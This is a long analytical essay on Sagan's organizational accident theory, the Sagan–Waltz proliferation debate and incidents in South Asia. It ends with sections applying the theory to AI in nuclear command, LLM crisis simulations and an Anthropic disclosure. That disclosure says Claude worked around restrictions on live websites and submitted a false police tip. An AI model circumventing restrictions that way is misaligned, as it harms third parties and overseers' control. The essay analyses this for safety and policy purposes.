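In *Learning from Normal Accidents* (2004), Sagan looks back on Perrow's influence and discusses the problems of managing technology in an increasingly complex and hazardous world. He had argued earlier that fear of blame discourages honest reports. In his part of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, written with Waltz and first published in 1995, he adds that leaders also save money by blaming an operator, since firing someone usually costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. After an accident becomes public, leaders need to be seen doing something, and adding another backup is an easy choice that also brings some unit more staff and money. An organization that misreads its accidents by blaming operators is therefore likely to add the wrong safeguards.

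After the tampering with missiles at Malmstrom in October 1962, someone altered the evidence before investigators could report it to higher authorities. American commands repeated many of that month's accident-prone operations during the 1973 alert. Even after the Thule crash, SAC planned to send armed bombers over the radar again in future crises.

Change tended to come from outside the organization. SAC moved its bombers to safer bases in the 1950s only after civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation bypassed its officers and briefed senior Air Force leaders directly. The Polaris missile submarine became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal, but the Navy's leaders did not want it, and its supporters had to seek the backing of a civilian committee.

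Sagan's recommendations reflect this distrust of self-reform. He wanted the United States to encourage civilian control of the military in new nuclear states, and to share technology that makes weapons safer in storage without making them readier for use. He opposed broader help because it might persuade those states that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert, which is another example of overcompensation. He also wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the new nuclear states, with very small arsenals, weapon components stored apart from the missiles and aircraft, and civilians in charge of the warheads.

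### The debate with Waltz

Waltz had argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons was more to be welcomed than feared, in a paper that the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf calls the classic statement of the optimists' position. He reasoned that a nuclear war would do so much damage that even a small risk of retaliation deters an attack, so leaders do not need to be especially wise as long as they care about what they could lose. He thought Westerners who doubted whether poorer countries could manage this were repeating an old imperial prejudice.

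Sagan replied that deterrence is stable only if no state launches a preventive war while its rival is still building a bomb, both sides' forces can survive a first strike, and neither arsenal is prone to accidental or unauthorized use. Waltz expected states to meet all three conditions because it is in their interest. Sagan thought that military organizations would often fail to act in their state's interest unless civilians controlled them firmly.

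Waltz argued that a preventive strike on an unfinished nuclear program would achieve little unless the attacker was ready to repeat it or occupy the country, and that fear would deter an attack once the rival had even a few bombs. Sagan answered by citing the American military. In 1954, a Joint Chiefs of Staff study group advocated deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. President Eisenhower refused, asking officers what they would do with such a victory. Sagan concedes that the United States did not come close to attacking, but he fears that nobody will be in a position to refuse in a country where the generals govern.

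Waltz thought survivable forces were easy to build, since a few warheads suffice and they are small enough to hide. Sagan collected cases in which routine practices revealed hidden forces. The Soviet Navy sent unencrypted messages to a missile submarine base through an undersea cable, and marked the cable with a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. American submariners tapped it and learned the submarines' patrol orders. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s. The Chinese case gives both men some support, though, because nobody attacked China in those years. Soviet leaders considered an attack in 1969, and Sagan thinks they held back at least partly because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert.

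Waltz and Sagan disagree most clearly about accidents. Waltz wrote that new nuclear states "have every incentive" to take good care of their weapons. Sagan does not dispute the incentive but doubts that it is enough. He points to Iraq, where United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War found a design for a bomb so unstable that it might have gone off on the workbench.

Some of these dangers come from efforts to protect the weapons. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), Geoff Forden of MIT considered a press report that Pakistan might keep part of its arsenal in a secret second store. He strongly doubted the report, but argued that if it were true, bases would need procedures for admitting unfamiliar teams with nuclear weapons in an emergency, and extremists could pose as such a team.

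### South Asia as a test

Sagan's older evidence from South Asia concerns preventive war. In 1962 Pakistan's senior officers urged President Ayub Khan to attack India while the Indian army was fighting China, and in 1965 his government went to war over Kashmir before India could complete a military build-up. These cases show that officers may favor war sooner over war later, but neither country had nuclear weapons then, so they don't show whether officers would do the same against a nuclear rival. The Brasstacks crisis of 1986–87 is a closer test. According to Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, some Indian officials may have considered provoking Pakistan into a conflict so that India could destroy its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. These officials mistakenly believed that Pakistan could not yet build a bomb.

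Waltz's best evidence comes from India and Pakistan, which fought large wars in 1965 and 1971. Since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, they have fought at Kargil in 1999, mobilized huge armies in 2001–02 and exchanged air strikes in 2019, but each time they stopped well short of full-scale war.

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, killing nobody. Pakistan's military said the missile was unarmed. India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly, and blamed a malfunction during routine maintenance. In August its air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. This is close to what Sagan would have predicted, including the punishment of the people nearest the accident, although the air force may also have changed its procedures.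 But the missile was not part of India's nuclear force, so the launch is only indirect evidence about how India guards its warheads. Waltz's supporters can also point out that Pakistan responded by protesting and demanding an inquiry.

Three years later the two countries fought for four days. Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April 2025, and India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May. By 10 May India was hitting air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's military manages the nuclear arsenal. Pakistan retaliated against Indian bases. Its military announced a meeting of the authority that oversees nuclear weapons, but the defense minister denied there was a meeting. A ceasefire followed the same day.

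Waltz, who died in 2013, claimed that the probability of *major* war between nuclear states approaches zero. Four days of strikes do not refute that, but they are evidence against the idea that nuclear weapons keep states from bombing each other's bases. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in their chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, had warned that governments tend to credit their own skill for surviving a crisis and so push further in the next one. India went further in 2025 than in 2019. But elected civilians ordered the strikes, so the strikes lend little support to Sagan's original argument that the danger comes from military organizations free of civilian control.

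Neither case shows how likely a nuclear war is. The calculation that caps the world's average yearly risk since 1945 at 3.7 percent caps South Asia's since 1998 at about 10 percent, which is compatible with both men's views. The cases also don't show what a stray missile would do in a crisis. One more missile might have made little difference in the middle of the fighting in May 2025. It would have been more dangerous in the two weeks after the Pahalgam killings, when Pakistan was expecting an attack and would have had good reason to think that it had begun.

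### How Sagan's view developed

By 2022 Sagan was concerned about political leaders as well as the military organizations under them. Narang and Sagan accept that nuclear deterrence remains a powerful restraint, but they argue that the newer nuclear states have avoided escalation largely through luck. They also describe dangers that Sagan gave little attention to in his first reply to Waltz: dictators whom nobody dares to contradict, crises among three nuclear states, and false reports on social media.

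Their example is the alert of January 2018, when Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents that a missile was on its way. American leaders did not overreact, they write, because redundant warning systems showed no attack, operators promptly admitted the mistake, and nobody in Washington expected North Korea to strike. However, "promptly" overstates the speed of the response, since residents waited 38 minutes for a correction. North Korea, by contrast, has an unreliable radar and no warning satellites, its officials can be killed for admitting mistakes, and at the time it feared an American attack. Sagan counts redundancy as a protection here, which fits his 2004 article if one reads it as a warning about badly chosen backups.

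Christopher Clary's chapter of the book gives Waltz some support. Clary concludes that the newer states' nuclear forces would probably survive a first strike, but that their governments will worry about losing them anyway. Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver explain that a government afraid of losing all its weapons may control them tightly in peacetime, then disperse them in a crisis and let field commanders decide on their use. Storing weapons in pieces under civilian guard, as Sagan earlier advised, makes an accident less likely on an ordinary day, but in a crisis it could leave a frightened government assembling and moving them in a hurry, with crews who have seldom done it.

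## Artificial intelligence: Sagan's statements and the use others make of the theory

Sagan has published very little on artificial intelligence. His January 2026 *Curriculum Vitae* has no publication with AI in its title. The most recent articles it lists concern nuclear and legal doctrine, American public support for using nuclear weapons, and what Americans think of the bombing of Hiroshima. When he described his current book to CISAC in September 2026, he spoke of attacks on other countries' nuclear programs and the law on targeting. Most of what connects him with AI comes from groups he belongs to, or from writers who apply the theory of accidents to machines.

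### Sagan's own record

Sagan came closest to the subject as an editor. He edited two issues of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, titled *Ethics, Technology & War* (fall 2016) and *The Changing Rules of War* (winter 2017). The first included *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, an article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Horowitz asked whether such weapons could work effectively, whether a person could still answer for what the weapons did, and whether leaving decisions about life and death to a machine violates human dignity. He thought the answers might differ for a single munition, a whole vehicle, and a system that plans an operation in place of a commander. Sagan did not endorse Horowitz's views by editing the issue, and the article is more about the ethics of war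 than about accidents in organizations.

In July 2025 Sagan attended a meeting in Chicago where Nobel laureates and nuclear experts discussed AI among many other dangers. In CISAC's *80 Years After Hiroshima*, he praises the participants for discussing "multiple nuclear risks and potential solutions from many different perspectives", but does not single out AI. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), one panel dealt with AI in nuclear command systems, but the panels were off the record.

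His recent comments on warning and launch decisions are more useful here, although they are about a film. Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) follows American officials who have less than twenty minutes to respond to a missile of unknown origin. Sagan and Shreya Lad reviewed it that December in "A House of Mistakes". According to the summary that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) sent to its readers, they argued that the film gets so many details wrong that its lessons are likely to be counterproductive and even dangerous. In The Un-Diplomatic Podcast's *A House of Dynamite (2025) w/ Scott Sagan*, Sagan said that no president would order nuclear strikes on loosely defined adversaries without firm attribution or confirmation. He also worried that the film would encourage faith in missile defense when it should encourage disarmament. One of the hosts, Lyle Rubin, doubted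 that American institutions deserved this much confidence in the current political climate.

Sagan's defense of the system is consistent with *The Limits of Safety*, which is mostly about the organizations that tell a president what is happening. A president who waits for confirmation still depends on those organizations to supply it. If Sagan is right about presidents, AI's effect on the quality of that confirmation matters more than the remote possibility that a machine will launch a missile by itself.

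### Statements by groups he belongs to

The Nobel Laureate Assembly lists Sagan as a member of the committee that organized the Chicago meeting. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts took part, and UChicago News reports that 13 laureates and 40 experts issued the closing declaration. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published it as *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). "Acknowledging the fallibility of AI", the signatories called on nuclear states to ensure meaningful human control over nuclear command and control, and to give leaders more time to judge whether their information is reliable. Because people are fallible too, they also asked for a two-person rule, requiring at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. UChicago News reports that they supported using AI to help monitor possible nuclear tests.

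Sagan evidently supported the declaration, since he told CISAC that the discussions had "helped us better craft a statement about practical steps". Its passage on AI is a statement by the signatories as a group rather than by Sagan individually.

Of the three requests, the one for more time fits his theory best, because it loosens the coupling between a warning and a response, so a false warning can be recognized as false before anyone acts on it. Herbert Lin, a CISAC colleague who also attended, called the very short decision times that leaders face today "intolerable". The two-person rule would be a large change for the United States, where the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. It protects well against one reckless or unwell person but much less against a false warning, since two people who read the same mistaken report may well agree.

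Human control has a similar weakness. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. He calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. A president could personally make every launch decision and still rely on a machine for all information about the attack.

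Sagan has also sat since 2020 on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to destroying itself. On 27 January 2026 the board moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. In its *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement*, the board noted that large language models were entering critical processes despite continuing worries about their accuracy and tendency to make things up. The board issues the statement collectively, and it weighs climate change and other technologies as well as nuclear weapons. The clock's setting is therefore little evidence of how much nuclear danger the members attribute to AI, and no evidence of Sagan's own estimate.

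### How writers on AI use the theory

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, applied normal accident theory to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). One of his cases was the Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scharre worried most about how far a failure could spread before anyone stopped it. When one soldier misidentifies a target, others won't necessarily make the same mistake, but every copy of an autonomous weapon may have the same flaw and fail at the same time.

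Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, extended the argument beyond weapons in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI applications often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks in competitive settings, where errors can cascade quickly and people may not notice them in time. He concluded that some large accidents are inevitable, but thought regulators could use the theory to decide where to be cautious. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside drew on both schools in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They cited Perrow on why accidents are hard to avoid, and pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control as evidence that a good safety culture can prevent catastrophes.

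These writers borrow more from Perrow and the Berkeley researchers than from Sagan. Perrow's ideas about complexity and coupling are easy to apply to software, and so is the Berkeley researchers' advice about safety culture. Sagan added that organizations have political reasons not to learn. To test that claim on an AI company or a military program, a researcher would need internal records like those he found in the nuclear archives. Without them, a writer can show that a system looks prone to accidents but not how its owners behave after one.

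More recent work on AI and nuclear weapons has focused on particular uses. Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered opportunities as well as risks, and they returned to that argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), as armed forces were building AI into more of their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 roundtable at which experts discussed what people who work on AI could learn from the nuclear age. They saw considerable room for policies to limit the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and considered how AI tools could also reduce nuclear risks.

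### Two sensors and one model

The United States looks for two independent kinds of physical evidence, a practice called dual phenomenology, before it treats a warning of missile attack as confirmed. This helped officers reject NORAD's false warning in June 1980. It is useful because heat-detecting satellites and ground radars make different mistakes. The rising moon set off a false warning from the radar at Thule in 1960, but it would not look like rocket exhaust to a satellite. In 1983 Soviet satellites gave a false warning because of sunlight reflected from clouds, which would not look like a missile on radar.

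But somebody or something has to interpret what the sensors detect. Suppose one AI model reads both sets of data and gives the duty officers its assessment of each. The two assessments would not be independent, even though the satellites and radars still were. The model has probably learned what an attack looks like from simulations, since there has never been a large nuclear missile attack, and a wrong assumption in the simulations could make it misread both sets of data. A faulty software update or an intruder could do the same. The model might also classify an ambiguous radar track as a missile because it had already classified the satellite data as a launch. Any of these would be a common-mode failure, and it would be hard to notice because the officers would still see two confirmations.

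Some invented numbers show how badly this could mislead them. Suppose that at a given moment the chance of a real attack is one in a million. Each assessment detects a real attack 99 percent of the time and gives a false alarm one time in a thousand when there is no attack. After one alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1 in 1,000. If the two assessments are independent, a second alarm raises it to about 50 percent. Now suppose that when the model wrongly reports an attack from one kind of data, it has a 10 percent chance of making the same mistake with the other. After two alarms, the chance of a real attack is then only about 1 percent, but officers who assumed independence would still put it at about 50 percent.

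This danger is an inference from Sagan's theory, and he has not made the argument himself. It also depends on a design that governments can avoid by using separate models, built by different teams from different data, or by keeping AI out of one of the two channels. Officers could also keep direct access to the sensors. AI might even have helped in June 1980, since a program that compared the command posts' screens could have flagged the disagreement within seconds. A model that looks for inconsistencies adds a check as long as it does not also produce the assessments it checks.

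In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, expects that over the next decade states will probably build AI into the systems that carry nuclear warnings and orders, and that it will play a larger part in advising on decisions. If he is right, the choice of design will matter soon. He notes that many experts who fear these uses of AI would weaken direct human involvement also see ways they could make nuclear relations more stable.

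### Reasons for less alarm

Horowitz, who wrote the *Daedalus* article on autonomous weapons, has since made a case for cautious optimism in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He reviews dangers that others have named, including miscalculation by machines, accidents, and escalation that bypasses the points where people could stop it. He argues that the effect of AI on stability may change as states gain knowledge and experience of it, because states that know about a risk have a reason to be careful with it.

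Horowitz is counting on organizations to learn, and Sagan's nuclear cases give reason to doubt that they will. NORAD's officers had seen the danger of testing on live computers before November 1979, but the accident still happened. Sagan's cases do not, however, answer Horowitz's point that governments have been discussing the dangers of AI in nuclear command before most of the systems exist. The false warnings of October 1962, by contrast, seem to have taken everyone by surprise. Early discussion puts governments in a better starting position, although the consensus Kimball describes covers only the launch decision and not the analysis of warnings.

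Some governments may also want the features that worry Sagan. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An automated threat is easier to believe because the government that makes it can less easily back down, but that government can also less easily stop a mistake. A state could understand the risk of accidents and still accept it to make its threats stronger. Horowitz's argument about caution applies best to states that have nothing to gain from tight coupling.

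Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to plan operations, but warns of significant risks, some inherent in machine learning, and proposes five principles for using it responsibly. Lin's distinction between uses is sensible, because a program used to choose which pump to inspect is much less dangerous than one used to warn a general of incoming missiles. But normal accident theory gives a reason to check what even a maintenance program is connected to. The false warning of June 1980 began in a routine check of the communication lines. A maintenance program is low-risk only if its errors cannot reach the warning system or disable several weapons or sensors at once.

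Lin later put more stress on how people use the machines. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Lin and Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, argue that current AI could help cause a nuclear war by worsening the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation, and flooding leaders with information during a crisis (Slovic and Lin, 2026). If they are right, more information can make a decision worse, much as Sagan argued that more guards can make a site less secure.

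Peter W. Singer, who writes on the future of war, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that AI is not going to start a nuclear war anytime soon, and that the fear of machines launching missiles has distracted researchers and officials from more realistic threats. This is a good objection to stories about a computer seizing control of the arsenal, but it has much less force against the problem of one model reading two sensors, where people make every decision but get wrong information from the model. In most of Sagan's near misses, too, it was humans who might have started a nuclear war.

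### What simulated crises can test

In early 2026 Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each had intelligence assessments, a range of escalation options and a chain of command. Payne also included accidents that made a model's action more aggressive than the one it had chosen. Only that model was told of the accident, so its opponent had to guess the intention from the action. Payne wanted to see whether the models could explain an unintended escalation, and whether their opponents could tell it from a deliberate attack.

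That is a reasonable way to study how models behave in a crisis, but the games cannot show how often accidents would happen. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents began only after a game had reached the nuclear level of escalation, and that they always produced a more severe action than the model intended. The number of wars that began by accident therefore depended partly on a rule Payne wrote.

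The games left out the inner workings of organizations, which are the subject of Sagan's theory. A single model played an entire government, so there was no radar crew running a test tape, no commander with a reason to soften a report, and no rival services competing for money. The experimenter introduced accidents from outside at a chosen rate, whereas Sagan asked how organizations produce accidents and what they do afterward. A simulation closer to his work would give agents different information and interests, let a fault arise in one part of the system, and record whether news of it reached the leaders. Even that would show only how models behave when they play officers, and real officers might behave differently.

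### Unintended actions at Anthropic

A recent case offers some evidence on reporting and learning, though applying Sagan's theory to it is this report's inference, not his. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

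In July one version, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Some of this resembles NORAD in 1979, when a simulated attack reached the live warning screens. Anthropic's evaluations were also tests connected to the real world, and both organizations cut or moved the connection only after something had gone through it. The tip in Philadelphia did no known damage because it was marked as spam at the receiving end. That is weak evidence of safety, since a more convincing tip might have taken up detectives' time.

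The delay is harder to interpret because it includes both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it took to report it. If discovery took most of the two months, the fault lay in the company's monitoring, and Perrow's half of the theory explains it well enough, because the company was running a system whose actions it could not easily see. If employees knew early and the news moved slowly through the company or to the police, the case would fit Sagan's half, in which people who report an accident have something to lose. The length of the delay alone does not show which explanation fits. That would be much clearer from the dates on which the first employee noticed the tip, senior managers heard of it and the company contacted the police.

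Anthropic's response counts partly against Sagan's pessimism. The company published an embarrassing account of its model's behavior and suspended internet access for every internal evaluation, not just the one that had failed. NORAD tended to fix only what had just broken. But a suspension is easy to order in the weeks after an accident and harder to sustain over time, because tests without the live internet are less realistic. The conditions Anthropic sets for restoring access would be better evidence of learning, as would detecting the next unintended action within days.
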